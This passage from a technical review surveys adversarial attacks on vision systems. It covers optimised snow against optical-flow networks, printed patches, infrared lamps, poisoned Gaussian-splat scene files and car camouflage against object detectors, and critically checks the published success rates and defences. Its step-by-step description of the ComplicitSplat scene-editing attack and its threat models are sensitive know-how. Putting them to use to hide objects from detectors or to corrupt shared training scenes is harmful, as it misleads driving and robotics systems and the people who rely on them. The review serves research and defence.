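Schmalfuss and colleagues also retrained RAFT with random snow in none, half or all of the frames from one part of its training data. The first three results columns show the change in output, and the last shows the end-point error against the true motion in Sintel's more realistic version, with effects such as motion blur. The random-snow figures come from different frames than the optimised ones, so the gap between those columns means little.

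| Snowy training frames | Random snow | Optimised snow | Optimised rain | Error without added weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 9.93 | 8.02 | 3.17 |
| Half | 0.91 | 3.76 | 5.96 | 3.16 |
| All | 0.83 | 3.48 | 5.61 | 3.38 |

Training with snow in half the frames reduced the effect of random snow by 78% and that of optimised snow by 62%, without reducing accuracy. It helped less with rain and barely changed the effect of random fog, which was 3.54 before and 3.52 after, probably because a drifting cloud of fog looks little like the thousands of small bright dots that make up snow. Putting snow in every frame added only a little more protection and made the network less accurate on these frames.

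This takes less computation than the usual defence, which generates new attacks throughout training and often makes the network less accurate on normal pictures. It also suggests that part of the original weakness came from unfamiliarity, since the standard training sets contain nothing like dense snow.

### Newer networks

The newest network tested against optimised weather is FlowFormer, from 2022. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) extended the snow and rain renderer and used it to test nine networks, including SEA-RAFT from 2024, but only with random weather. It used Spring, another set of animated scenes, and set the strength of each effect by how much it changed the image.

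Rain changed SEA-RAFT's output by 16.73 pixels on average, compared with 42.41 for RAFT and 63.71 for FlowNet2. A change in brightness moved SEA-RAFT's output by only 0.21 pixels. Snow affected SEA-RAFT more than RAFT, with average changes of 8.54 and 7.16 pixels, and it shifted the estimate by more than a pixel in 61% of SEA-RAFT's pixels and 37% of RAFT's. Across all nine networks, the more accurate ones tended to do better in bad weather, though Oei and colleagues describe the trend as weak.

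Researchers have therefore tested current networks on ordinary rendered weather, but these studies don't show how the networks would perform on weather optimised to mislead them. The networks may have been tested against other attacks, since *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) lists a benchmark, FlowBench, that includes adversarial attacks.

### Why optimised snow is a test and not a weapon

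Nobody can arrange 3,000 falling snowflakes, and Schmalfuss and colleagues call manipulating real weather "clearly impossible". Even if an attacker could do it, they would need a new pattern for every pair of frames and every network, and optimising snow for Sintel's test frames can take several days on a powerful graphics processor. An attacker who could insert rendered snow into a car's video feed could also change the pixels directly, which worked better against the three most accurate networks.

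They argue that the results matter even without an attacker. Cars do drive through snow, whereas pixel noise optimised against a particular network is unlikely to appear by accident. Snow can also change a picture a great deal without looking suspicious. An engineer who wants to know how badly a network could fail in normal-looking weather learns more by searching for snowfall that makes it fail than by trying a few random snowfalls.

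This is a good argument for the method, but it doesn't show how often such failures happen. Real snow will practically never match 21,000 optimised numbers, and the gradient search finds a bad arrangement, but not necessarily the worst one. The random-snow figures seem more relevant to everyday driving, and they are already bad for the older networks.

### Printed patches and repeating patterns

Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, optimised small round patches, which an attacker can print, to reverse the direction of the motion that a network estimates. They averaged over random positions, small rotations and small changes of size, and pasted the patch into the same place in both frames, as if it were stuck to the windscreen.

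On KITTI, a patch covering 0.1% of the image raised the end-point error of FlowNetC (2015) from 14.56 to 29.07 pixels, and a patch covering 0.5% raised it to 40.27. The errors spread far beyond the patch. In one example, a patch covering 0.53% of the image disturbed about half of it. The 0.5% patch raised the error of PWC-Net (2018) only from 11.03 to 11.50 pixels.

Ranjan and colleagues also made one patch using FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and moved it between frames like a fixed object in the street. The patch raised the error of FlowNetC, which they had not used to make it, to 86.12. The errors of two classical methods without neural networks hardly changed, with one going from 4.52 to 4.66 and the other from 9.20 to 9.17.

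These figures all come from pasted patches. In the *Supplementary Material* (2019), Ranjan, Janai and colleagues present their tests with a printed patch as a video. It shows that the effect can survive printing, but not how often or from what distance. They suggest that an attacker could put a patch on a windscreen, a traffic sign or another vehicle. Cyber Valley's news item about the work, *Color patch could throw self-driving vehicles off track*, calls the risk to cars on the road "extremely low" and reports that the researchers warned the major manufacturers months earlier as a precaution.

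Schrodi and colleagues later found that Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the input images for FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently from their training images. With a patch 102 pixels wide in the worst possible place, correcting the scaling reduced FlowNet2's error from 27.59 to 12.40, close to the 10.07 it had without a patch. FlowNetC was still vulnerable, with an error of 52.66 with the patch and 11.50 without it.

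Ranjan and colleagues had blamed the encoder-decoder design, in which a network compresses the picture and then expands it again. Schrodi and colleagues pointed out that FlowNetS has that design but no correlation layer, and is fairly robust. They then ran FlowNetC on a picture with an adversarial patch, but replaced the correlation layer's output with its output for a harmless patch of random noise. The error dropped from 25.95 to 12.67. Making the same swap in the connection that bypasses the correlation layer did not help.

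The optimised patches contain repeating patterns, and FlowNetC calculates each feature it compares from a window of only 31 by 31 pixels. For about a third of the points in a round patch 102 pixels across, that window contains only the pattern. The correlation layer then finds many equally good matches, and the later layers spread the resulting errors to the rest of the picture. This is a version of the aperture problem, a long-known difficulty in motion estimation, in which a view through a small opening doesn't show enough to determine how a pattern moves.

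If that is the cause, an attacker shouldn't need to optimise anything. Schrodi and colleagues drew a disc of black and white stripes by hand, and in the worst position it raised FlowNetC's error to 46.12, nearly as high as the optimised patch did. The error of RAFT, whose window is 106 pixels wide, rose from 5.86 to 8.69.

The remedy was to add layers before the correlation step until the window was 103 pixels wide, too wide to fit inside the 102-pixel patch. The resulting network, Robust FlowNetC, was also trained with RAFT's better procedure, and its worst error with the striped disc was 13.08. RAFT's worst error rose from 8.69 to 19.12 when it was given FlowNetC's narrow window and another component was removed. Together, the two experiments are convincing evidence that the window is the main cause.

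But Robust FlowNetC was the second most affected of the six networks in the snow tests. A wider window resolves the ambiguity of a striped disc, but snow covers the whole picture, so even a wider window may contain little undisturbed background.

### Filters that remove patches

Another possible defence is to find the patch and remove it before the picture reaches the network. Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Defenses*, tested two such filters, LGS and ILP, on seven networks. Both look for areas with sharp changes in brightness or colour. LGS darkens these areas, and ILP fills them in from the surrounding pixels.

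Street scenes have many sharp edges, so the filters also damage images that contain no patch. On KITTI, GMA's end-point error rose from 0.61 to 1.55 pixels with LGS and to 1.39 with ILP. All the other networks also became less accurate.

Only FlowNetC gained any protection. Without a filter, a patch changed its output by 73.74 pixels on average outside the patch, and LGS reduced this to 3.75. When Scheurer and colleagues optimised the patch to get past LGS, the change rose to 23.36. With ILP and a patch optimised against it, the change was 55.26, so most of the benefit was gone.

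For the other six networks, the filters appeared to make the patches more harmful. The change in RAFT's output rose from 0.33 without a filter to 1.45 with LGS. Part of this increase comes from measuring change instead of error. When a patch is full of sharp edges, the filter acts on the patch and leaves more of the street untouched. The network's estimate for the street can then improve, but any change counts as damage under this measure. The lost accuracy on normal pictures is a better reason to avoid these filters, especially since RAFT and the newer networks hardly need protection from patches.

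### Infrared lights

*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses infrared light. The researchers fixed nine infrared lamps to a plastic plate and moved it along a track in front of a camera. People can't see the light, but many cameras detect it because their makers leave out the infrared filter to improve pictures in the dark. The researchers imagine a thief or a driver using such lamps to evade a surveillance camera.

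Flow estimation assumes that an object keeps the same brightness from one frame to the next, and the lamps break this assumption by changing intensity between frames. Nobody can calculate gradients through a real lamp and camera, so the attack uses a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations of brightness, keeps the best and recombines them. This search is too slow for a moving object, so a small network trained on the results chooses each new setting in real time. The attacker doesn't need access to the flow network's internals, but does have to see its output while preparing the attack.

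The results are hard to interpret because the paper gives no end-point error. Its main score is close to 1 when the flow picture is blank. With RAFT at its usual settings, the score was about 0.92 under attack and about 0.82 without it, presumably because most of the picture was motionless background. The attacked score also fell as the plate moved faster, from 0.93 at 6 centimetres per second to 0.84 at 33. The paper doesn't list scores without the attack for each speed, so it isn't clear how much of the effect remained at the higher speeds.

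The camera stayed within 1.2 metres of the plate, and even the fastest run was slower than walking pace. You et al. tested only RAFT and PWC-Net, and described RAFT as state of the art although it was six years old by then.

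## Rendered objects and altered 3D reconstructions against object detectors

An attacker can hide an object from a detector by changing another object near it. In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) put a 3D model of a rabbit on a desk in a rendered room and slightly changed the rabbit's shape or colours. Some versions made the detector YOLOv3 miss the desk, and others made it miss everything in the room.

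### Early attacks in rendered scenes

YOLOv3 divides a picture into a grid, and each cell proposes several boxes with a confidence for every kind of object. To hide the desk, Xiao and colleagues minimised the highest confidence that any box gave to the label "table":

loss = max over all cells and boxes of confidence("table")

Once even the highest value is below the detector's threshold, no box for the desk remains. The rabbit can affect this value because the network also uses the area around a box.

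In a second test, they rendered an object into a real outdoor photograph and estimated the light from the sky so that the shading matched. They hid a dog in one version and a bicycle in another by changing the object's shape. In a third test, they checked whether an edit still works in a different renderer. They optimised the rabbit in a simple renderer, then loaded it into Mitsuba, which also simulates light bouncing between surfaces. The rabbit still hid a chair, although they had only a rough estimate of Mitsuba's lighting.

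These are all single examples, and the paper gives no success rate for detectors. Its success rates of almost 100% are for image classifiers tested from the camera position used in the optimisation, and they dropped when the camera moved. The table shows how often a reshaped object was given the wrong label the attacker had chosen, in 20 new views from the same range of horizontal angles.

| Views used to optimise the shape | 15° range | 35° range | 60° range |
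|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

The classifier tests also suggest that the detector example in Mitsuba may have been a favourable case. When both renderers used the same camera and lighting settings, about 60% of the reshaped objects still got a wrong label in Mitsuba, but rarely the one the attacker had chosen.

*REVAMP* (Hull, Wang and Chau, 2023) is free software for this kind of attack. It lets the user pick a scene, an object, a false label and a number of camera positions, then optimises the object's texture. It uses a newer, differentiable version of Mitsuba, so the optimisation accounts for shadows, reflections and refraction. The paper's examples include a mailbox on a city street detected as a stop sign, an underwater cube detected as an aeroplane, and a flat-topped hill detected as a bus.

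*REVAMP* is a two-page description of a demonstration and reports no success rates or numbers of views. It describes a fictional engineer at a self-driving car company who has to change a mailbox heavily before the detector detects a stop sign, and then only with low confidence. This story isn't evidence about any real detector.

### Tampering with a stored scene

The rabbit and the mailbox stand in for objects that somebody might one day build or paint. More recent attacks target the digital scene itself. Researchers photograph a place, reconstruct it as a NeRF or as Gaussian splats, and render new views of it to train or test robots and driving software. Anyone who changes the stored scene also changes the pictures that others render from it. (Researchers also use splats to design camouflage for real cars and to measure patches, but in that work the splat is a tool and not the target.)

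In *NeRFail* (2024), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the training photographs of several objects and trained new NeRFs on them. When they optimised the noise separately for each photograph, classifiers mislabelled less than 3% of the resulting renderings, presumably because a NeRF keeps what is consistent across views and averages out the rest. They then made the noise consistent across photographs by attaching it to points in 3D space, which raised the success rate of their simpler method to between 61% and 99%, depending on the classifier and the views.

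Splats give an attacker another option, because each blob can look a different colour from different directions. The file stores these colours as spherical harmonics, the smooth patterns that Liu and colleagues used to describe light. A blob typically has 27 coefficients, nine for each colour channel.

As a simplified example, suppose the brightness of a blob on a car roof is

brightness = 0.3 + 0.5·z²

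where z is 0 for a camera level with the roof and 1 for a camera directly above it. The blob looks dark (0.3) from the side and light (0.8) from above. At 45 degrees, z² is 0.5 and the brightness is 0.55, halfway between the two. The colour can't switch abruptly, so an appearance meant for one direction tends to leak into neighbouring ones. Even so, many such blobs together can show a car from the side and a piece of road from above.

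### CLOAK and DAGGER

In June 2025, Hull and colleagues used this property in an attack they call CLOAK. They rendered a virtual car from 210 angles. The car looked normal from 110 of them, had a road texture in 80 overhead views and showed a stop sign in 20 views from directly behind. They then trained a splat on all 210 pictures. The attacker controls the training pictures but needs no access to the detector.

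YOLOv8 found the car in 80 of the 110 ordinary views and missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views. The paper gives no count for the 20 rear views.

The edit may not have caused all 78 overhead misses. YOLOv8 also missed the car in 30 (27%) of the views where it looked normal, and the paper doesn't report how often the model missed an unedited car from above. If that rate was also 27%, about 22 of the 78 misses would have happened anyway. The number could well be higher, since detectors often do badly on cars seen from above. In a later test by the same group, with a different setup, YOLOv8 found an unedited car in only about 32% of overhead views. At that rate, about 55 of the 78 misses would have happened without the edit.

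The second attack, DAGGER, changes the finished splat. It needs the scene file and full access to the detector, in this case Faster R-CNN. Hull and colleagues adjusted only the target object's colour coefficients, using the gradient of the detector's loss. After 11 steps, the detector labelled a car as a person with more than 70% confidence. In other versions of the attack, it labelled the car as an elephant and a stop sign as a television. These are again individual examples without a success rate.

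### ComplicitSplat

Two months later, the group described an attack that needs neither the training pictures nor the detector. In Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ComplicitSplat*, the attacker starts with a downloaded scene file and works in three steps:

1. Render the scene from many directions.
2. Choose a range of directions, such as overhead, and have an image generator edit about 25 of those renderings according to a text instruction, such as giving the car a grass texture.
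3. Continue training the splat so that it matches the edited pictures in the chosen range and the original scene everywhere else, with new edits from time to time as the scene changes.

The third step minimises

α · (difference from the edited pictures) + β · (difference from the original scene)

The second term stops the edit from spreading into neighbouring views. When the researchers turned a horse into a zebra without this term, the stripes appeared in those views too. The whole attack takes about 36 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

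They tried it on eight scenes, including a fruit bowl, a chair, a statue and a horse. The scenes came from the rendering program Blender, their own photographs of real objects, and public websites. The main success rates are for a car seen from above and a stop sign seen from the front. These rates include only views in which the detector found the unedited object, which avoids the problem with the CLOAK figures.

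| Detector | Views in which it found the unedited car | Car as grass | Car as road | Stop sign as clock | Stop sign as soccer ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 126 | 43% | 11% | 48% | 20% |
| YOLOv5 | 119 | 65% | 31% | 48% | 40% |
| YOLOv8 | 50 | 98% | 100% | 58% | 48% |
| YOLOv11 | 92 | 58% | 82% | 63% | 52% |
| Faster R-CNN | 65 | 88% | 89% | 84% | 47% |
| DETR | 57 | 75% | 42% | 54% | 38% |
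| All six, pooled | 509 | 65% | 51% | 59% | 40% |

YOLOv8's 100% rate is less impressive given that it found the unedited car in only 50 views, compared with 126 for YOLOv3 (first column). YOLOv3, the oldest YOLO version in the test, was the hardest to fool with either car texture. The pooled rates give more weight to detectors that found the car in more views. A plain average of the six rates would be 71% for grass and 59% for road.

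The attack was often weaker on a splat made from photographs of a real blue car. Average precision, scored from 0 to 1, combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. YOLOv3's average precision fell only from 0.82 to 0.70, but Faster R-CNN's fell from 0.41 to 0.01.

It isn't clear how much the overhead attack depends on colours that change with viewing direction. When Hull and colleagues repeated the grass attack with one fixed colour per blob, YOLOv3's average precision fell from 0.79 for the unedited car to 0.48, compared with 0.49 for the full version. They conclude that removing the coefficients that vary the colour is no defence, and that the attack needs them only to hide the edit from other directions. But people on the ground can hardly see a car's roof anyway, and the paper doesn't report how the fixed-colour car looked from the ground.

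The altered view shows something that looks like grass, and a person who saw only that view might miss the car too. Most attacks in this field instead rely on a subtle flaw in the detector. Most of the effect here comes from the image generator's edits. In a check on 23 to 30 edited views per detector, the edited pictures fooled all six detectors every time, and the splat's renderings of the same views fooled them 93% to 100% of the time. The lower rates in the table come from a wider set of views.

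### Two defences that were built for other attacks

A revised version of the paper tests the attack against two defences. *DefenseSplat* (2026) filters fine detail out of the training pictures to remove noise that makes a splat grow until it uses too much memory. *DEGauss* makes small changes to a splat before its owner publishes it, so that later attempts to edit it go wrong. Hull and colleagues report that their attack kept 93.9% of its effect against *DefenseSplat* and 97.5% against *DEGauss*.

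These figures are the share of the drop in detection that remained after each defense, not success rates. On average, the detectors found the object in 70.1% of views of the original scenes and 25.6% of views of the attacked ones, a drop of 44.5 percentage points. *DefenseSplat* raised detection to 28.3%, recovering 6.1% of the drop and leaving the 93.9% reported in the paper. *DEGauss* raised it to 26.7%, recovering 2.5% of the drop.

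The average for *DEGauss* combines very different results:

| Edit | Original scene | Attacked | Attacked, with *DefenseSplat* | Attacked, with *DEGauss* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car as grass | 52.8% | 24.8% | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| Car as road | 52.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 3.6% |
| Stop sign as clock | 82.5% | 26.3% | 32.7% | 42.6% |
| Stop sign as ball | 82.5% | 28.8% | 46.7% | 57.1% |
| Chair as flooring | 82.4% | 10.5% | 12.8% | 13.6% |
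| Horse as zebra | 64.4% | 34.6% | 32.6% | 42.9% |

*DEGauss* restored about half of the lost detections for the stop sign that looked like a ball, but the detectors almost never found the car in the scenes it protected. With the two car rows excluded, it restored roughly a quarter of the loss. The paper doesn't report detection rates for protected but unattacked scenes, so the defence itself may have made the car harder to detect.

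Neither defence came with public code, so Hull and colleagues wrote their own versions. They argue that their *DEGauss* can't have caused the result because it was no stronger than the original. This seems backwards, since the worry is that their version was weaker. It did worse than the published figures on six of the nine measurements of how well it disrupts editing. Even a perfect copy would be only an indirect test, because neither defence targets this kind of edit.

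### Finding an altered file

A user could instead check a scene for tampering. Bui-Huynh, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Detectability in 3DGS Poisoning*, tested 15 automatic detectors on 37 clean scenes and 414 altered versions. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random altered scene as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best score for any attack was 0.806. For an attack that mainly changes the colours that depend on viewing direction, the best score was 0.488, no better than guessing.

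The benchmark doesn't include *ComplicitSplat*, which may be easier to find than the attack that scored 0.488. That attack hides a faint watermark, whereas *ComplicitSplat* repaints whole objects and changes other properties of the blobs. However, an inspector can see the repainting only from the right direction.

That could also be a problem for *GS-Checker* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which tries to locate the altered blobs. It renders the scene from many viewpoints, runs a forgery detector on each picture and first marks a blob as altered if most views agree. It then refines the result by comparing the blobs' properties. The initial vote could miss an edit that shows only from above. According to the survey *Intellectual Property Protection for 3D Gaussian Splatting Assets* (2026), this was the only method of its kind as of February 2026.

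A simpler check is to compare the file with a checksum or digital signature from its original publisher, which reveals any later change. This doesn't help if the publisher made the edit or built the scene from altered pictures.

### Who could do this, and what it would affect

CLOAK would suit someone who supplies the pictures for a reconstruction, such as a contractor. DAGGER requires the finished file and a copy of the detector, so it suits an insider or someone whose target uses a published model. *ComplicitSplat* requires the least, because anyone who can download a scene, write a text instruction and rent a powerful graphics processor could make the edit. The attacker must then get the altered file to the victim, for example by uploading it to a sharing site or replacing the copy on a company's server. Hull and colleagues name Polycam and SuperSplat as sources of scenes, and note that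 the original photographs are often unavailable, so users can't compare a scene with them.

They consider the training and testing of systems for driving, drone flight and robot grasping to be vulnerable. If engineers test a detector in an altered scene, the detector will look worse than it is, and they may find the edit when they examine the failures. If they train a detector on renderings with the original labels, it would learn to detect some patches of grass as cars. That could do more lasting harm, but none of these papers reports training a model on an altered scene or running a robot with one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

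These edits do not change the real scene, so a passing car's camera still sees the stop sign at a junction even if somebody has edited the stored copy. Hull and colleagues suggest that a car could hide from overhead surveillance this way, but that would work only if the surveillance system analysed renderings of the altered file instead of live video. Nobody could paint the direction-dependent colours onto a real car, and *ComplicitSplat* explicitly excludes physical objects from its threat model.

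For the same reason, tests on rendered images are more informative here than for camouflage or patches. The victim's software would receive the same kind of rendering as the detectors in the experiment, with no printer, weather or camera in between.

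## Vehicle camouflage tested in simulators and on printed models

Most researchers who design camouflage for real cars follow the same steps:

1. Collect pictures of a virtual car from many angles and distances, usually in CARLA.
2. Optimise a texture for the car over all these views until a detector's confidence falls.
3. Test the texture on new CARLA pictures, with several detectors.
4. Print it, stick it on a model car and photograph the model from all sides.

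The methods differ mainly in the second step, where each tried to fix a weakness in earlier work.

### From full coverage to weather and light

Early camouflage covered only part of the car, so it stopped working when the camera moved to an unpainted side. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) covered everything except the glass, tyres and lights. It optimised the texture against YOLOv3 to reduce the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, the confidence that the box contains an object, and the confidence that the object is a car.

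They also extended DAS, an older method that paints the roof, bonnet and doors, to cover the whole body. In CARLA, the share of pictures in which detectors found the car then fell by 11 to 19 percentage points. FCA lowered it by a further 17 to 28 points, so coverage explains only part of the improvement.

FCA renders the car separately and pastes it over the car in the CARLA picture, which loses effects such as shadows falling across the paint. CARLA draws these effects but doesn't provide gradients. In *DTA*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict how CARLA would draw the same car in different paint. The training pictures showed a car in 50 flat colours at each position.

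As a simplified example, suppose a point on the door has a brightness of 0.21 when the paint is 0.2 and 0.69 when the paint is 0.8. Then

brightness = 0.8 × paint + 0.05

The network can now predict that a paint value of 0.5 will give a brightness of 0.45. It also gives the optimiser a gradient of 0.8. The brightness and gradient would both be different in shade, and the network learns to estimate them from the picture.

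DTA optimises a square of 16 by 16 pixels and repeats it over the car. The repeated pattern is easier to apply and looks similar from every side. But the method uses a simple flat projection, which Suryanto and colleagues say can be inaccurate on complex shapes. Their next method, ACTIVE (2023), uses what *RenderBender* calls tri-planar mapping, which projects the pattern from three perpendicular directions so curved bodywork stretches it less. RAUCA (2024), from another group, added a network that extracts the weather and light from each picture and applies them to the painted car.

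### Building the scene from photographs

These methods all need a mesh of the car and a simulated town. *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces both with a Gaussian splat, a 3D model made of coloured blobs fitted to photographs. Its method, PGA, moves the blobs onto the car's surface, because a blob inside the body can show through from some angles. It then changes only the part of each blob's colour that is the same from every direction, because a printed pattern can reproduce only that part.

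Detectors use the surroundings as well as the car, so a pattern may work only against one background. To address this, PGA also adds faint noise to the background before each update. The noise makes the car easier to detect, and PGA then optimises the pattern to prevent detection despite the noise.

R-PGA, which Lou and colleagues published in March 2026, adds the separate lighting and the focus on the hardest conditions described earlier. To find those conditions, it keeps a difficulty score s for each combination of angle, distance and light, and updates the score whenever it tries that combination:

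s ← 0.5 · s + 0.5 · (current loss)

chance of choosing a combination = e^s ÷ (sum of e^s over all combinations)

The loss is high when the detector is still confident. If two combinations scored 0.9 and 0.1, the method would choose the harder one 69% of the time.

Lou and colleagues say this guarantees "uniform robustness" because it minimises an upper bound on the worst loss, but the bound can exceed that loss by up to ln M, where M is the number of combinations. If the loss is the confidence for one picture, it is at most 1, but with 100 combinations the bound is never below 4.6. We therefore learn almost nothing about the worst view from the guarantee. Their ablation is better evidence. Average precision across six detectors in CARLA was 0.10 without this sampling and 0.07 with the full method.

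### Results in CARLA and on physical cars

The FCA figures are the percentage of pictures in which the detector found the car, and the other figures are average precision from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the result for the plain car first and the camouflaged car second. FCA's texture was made for YOLOv3, so both of its rows show transfer to other detectors, while the remaining rows show white-box attacks.

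| Method and detector | In CARLA | In photographs | Physical object | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, YOLOv5 | 92% → 32% | 100% → 65% | Toy car, scale not stated | 144 |
| FCA, Faster R-CNN | 86% → 34% | 89% → 24% | Same toy car | 144 |
| DTA, EfficientDet-D0 | 0.98 → 0.34 | 0.94 → 0.34 | 1:10 printed Tesla Model 3 | About 80 |
| PGA, Faster R-CNN | 0.82 → 0.07 | 0.86 → 0.21 | 1:24 Audi Q5 at 50 cm | Not stated |
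| PGA, Faster R-CNN | None | 0.88 → 0.26 | Full-size Volkswagen Golf Sportsvan | Not stated |
| R-PGA, YOLOv3 | 0.53 → 0.02 | 0.91 → 0.28 | 1:24 Audi Q5 | About 1,200 |

Every pattern made the physical car harder to detect, but some detectors were affected much less than others. YOLOv5 still found FCA's toy car in 94 of the 144 photographs. R-PGA's plain car scored only 0.53 in CARLA, probably because the test included views from directly overhead.

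The physical tests did not include a car with a random pattern as a control. Suryanto and colleagues tested one in CARLA, where it reduced EfficientDet-D0's average precision from 0.98 to 0.62, more than half the drop DTA caused. With YOLOv4, the plain car scored 0.99, the random pattern 0.89 and DTA 0.76. Some of the effect in the photographs may also come from the car's unusual paint, but none of these papers measured how much.

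The table can't show which method is best because the detectors, views and measures differ. Each of the four papers found its own method strongest, and the older methods often did much worse when other researchers tested them. In the DTA paper's physical test, DTA lowered EfficientDet-D0's score to 0.34. When Lou and colleagues put a DTA pattern on their 1:24 car, YOLOv3's score fell only from 0.91 to 0.83, and in low light the score hardly changed.

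ACTIVE, a method from 2023, scored 0.33 on the same test, close to R-PGA's 0.28. Lou and colleagues instead compare R-PGA with a later version of RAUCA, which they call the best rival although it scored 0.35. They also left PGA out of the physical comparison, so it isn't clear that R-PGA, the relightable version, improves on PGA outside the simulator. The simulated comparisons also have a labelling problem, because two tables assign the same YOLOv3 scores to different rival methods.

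### Partial and full coverage

The main comparison in *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (PGA, 2025) uses patterns that cover only part of the car, which are cheaper to apply. This puts methods designed for full coverage at a disadvantage. The supplement repeats the comparison with full coverage. The figures below are for a distance of 10 metres in CARLA, averaged over four detectors and two kinds of weather. The plain car scored 0.89.

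| Method | Partial coverage | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| FCA | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| DTA | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| ACTIVE | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| RAUCA | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| PGA | 0.22 | 0.06 |

PGA was 0.17 ahead of RAUCA with partial coverage but only 0.04 ahead with full coverage. With full coverage, every older method except FCA roughly matched or beat PGA's partial-coverage result. An attacker who can wrap the whole car may gain more from doing that than from using a newer optimiser.

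Full coverage also makes the pattern transfer better to other detectors. PGA's patterns were made to attack Faster R-CNN, but in sunny weather at 10 metres they lowered YOLOv5's score from 0.92 to 0.46 with partial coverage and to 0.13 with full coverage.

### Full-size cars, camera angles and current detectors

Full-size tests are rare, and only the PGA paper includes one among the four in the results table. Lou and colleagues filmed a Golf Sportsvan with a drone, reconstructed it from 282 frames, applied the pattern as stickers and filmed it again. The test shows that the method can work on a real car without a mesh or a simulated town. But they report the result for only one car and one detector, and they had full access to that detector.

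The drone also takes its pictures from above. PGA's tests in CARLA used a camera pointing down by 20 to 60 degrees. Faster R-CNN scored 0.21 at 20 degrees and less than 0.05 at every steeper angle. The camouflage therefore worked worst at the angle closest to a driver's view, since a camera in the car behind looks almost straight ahead. R-PGA's physical photographs were taken at 30 and 60 degrees. DTA's simulated tests used shallower angles of 0, 15 and 30 degrees.

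These steep angles would suit somebody hiding a vehicle from a drone. Some researchers' military links may be one reason for the interest in such views. FCA has several authors from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, and South Korea's defence procurement agency helped to fund DTA.

There are also few results for current detectors. R-PGA is the newest method in the table, but its physical test used only YOLOv3 (2018). In CARLA, Lou and colleagues also tried its pattern on two larger models, DINO (2023) and GLIP (2022). DINO's score fell from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67, while YOLOv3's fell almost to zero. Lou and colleagues conclude that R-PGA effectively compromises "even the most advanced large-scale vision systems", which seems too strong because both models still found the car most of the time. None of the four papers tested YOLOv11, which Hull and colleagues had already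 used in their 2025 attack on stored scenes.

The 1:18 model car mentioned earlier carried a pattern made to attack several models at once, using a method from May 2026. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* also reports that a pattern made for an SUV remained effective on a sports car and a minibus in the simulator. This could save an attacker from repeating the optimisation for every vehicle.

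### What a scale model leaves out

**Gloss.** Most real cars have shiny lacquer, while the printed models tend to have dull surfaces, such as the matte film on the 1:18 car. Lacquer reflects the sky, which adds light to both the dark and bright parts of the pattern. Suppose two patches have brightnesses of 0.05 and 0.5, a ratio of 1 to 10. If the reflection adds 0.04 to both, the ratio drops to 1 to 6. At a shallow angle, where lacquer reflects much more, it might add 0.3, reducing the ratio to about 1 to 2.3. The optimiser chose the pattern for its contrasts, so losing them could weaken it.

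Lighting affects even matte patterns. R-PGA's camouflaged 1:24 model car scored 0.18 in normal light, 0.30 in strong light and 0.36 in low light, while the plain car scored 0.91 to 0.92 in all three.

A 1:24 model car photographed from 20 to 50 centimetres away corresponds to a real car about 5 to 12 metres away, and one photographed from a metre away corresponds to a real car 24 metres away. A vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers 24 metres in less than a second. A driving system has to detect the car ahead from much farther away, and these tests don't cover such distances.

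Wang and colleagues report that FCA succeeded 100% of the time from most angles at 20 units, their largest simulated distance, but this rate counts only pictures in which the detector found the plain car. At 15 units, one group of 90 pictures has a success rate of 80.85%. The only fraction that fits is 38 out of 47, so the detector had missed the plain car in the other 43 pictures. It probably missed even more at 20 units, so the perfect scores may come from only a few pictures.

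The models stood still, so the tests did not account for motion blur. A car crossing in front of a camera at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 14 centimetres during a 1/100-second exposure. On a 1:24 model, that would be a smear of about 6 millimetres, enough to blend the finer parts of a pattern. Blur should matter less when the camera is in a vehicle following the car, because both move at a similar speed.

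Suryanto and colleagues took their photographs with a Samsung phone, and Wang and colleagues used a Xiaomi phone. Phones adjust contrast and sharpen edges to make photographs look good. A car's camera may have a wider lens and lower resolution, and may compress its video. These differences could weaken or strengthen the pattern's effect, and still photographs of a toy can't show which.

Small prints can also weaken an attack, as the traffic-sign tests suggested. Scale-model tests can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well an attack would work at full size, and no simple correction accounts for the difference.

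### How conspicuous the patterns are

Camouflage hides a car from software but usually not from people, so the attacker's main concern is looking suspicious. Suryanto and colleagues point out that painting a car is legal, whereas altering a traffic sign is not, and that the authorities are more likely to remove an altered sign. They did not try to make their DTA camouflage look natural.

Wang and colleagues write that FCA's pattern "seems natural to humans", but they didn't test this with people. Their smoothness penalty lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points, but a smooth pattern can still look very odd on a car.

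PGA instead chooses colours from the surroundings. It groups the background pixels into a few main colours and penalises paint that differs from them. The weight of this penalty, which also covers printability and closeness to the original paint, turns out to matter a great deal:

| Weight of the penalties | Faster R-CNN's average precision |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 (the setting used) | 0.03 |
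| 1 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.89 |

The attack fails completely at a weight of 1 or more. A less conspicuous pattern may still work at a weight between 0.1 and 1, but the researchers didn't test that range. Colours taken from the surroundings also may no longer match once the car drives somewhere else.

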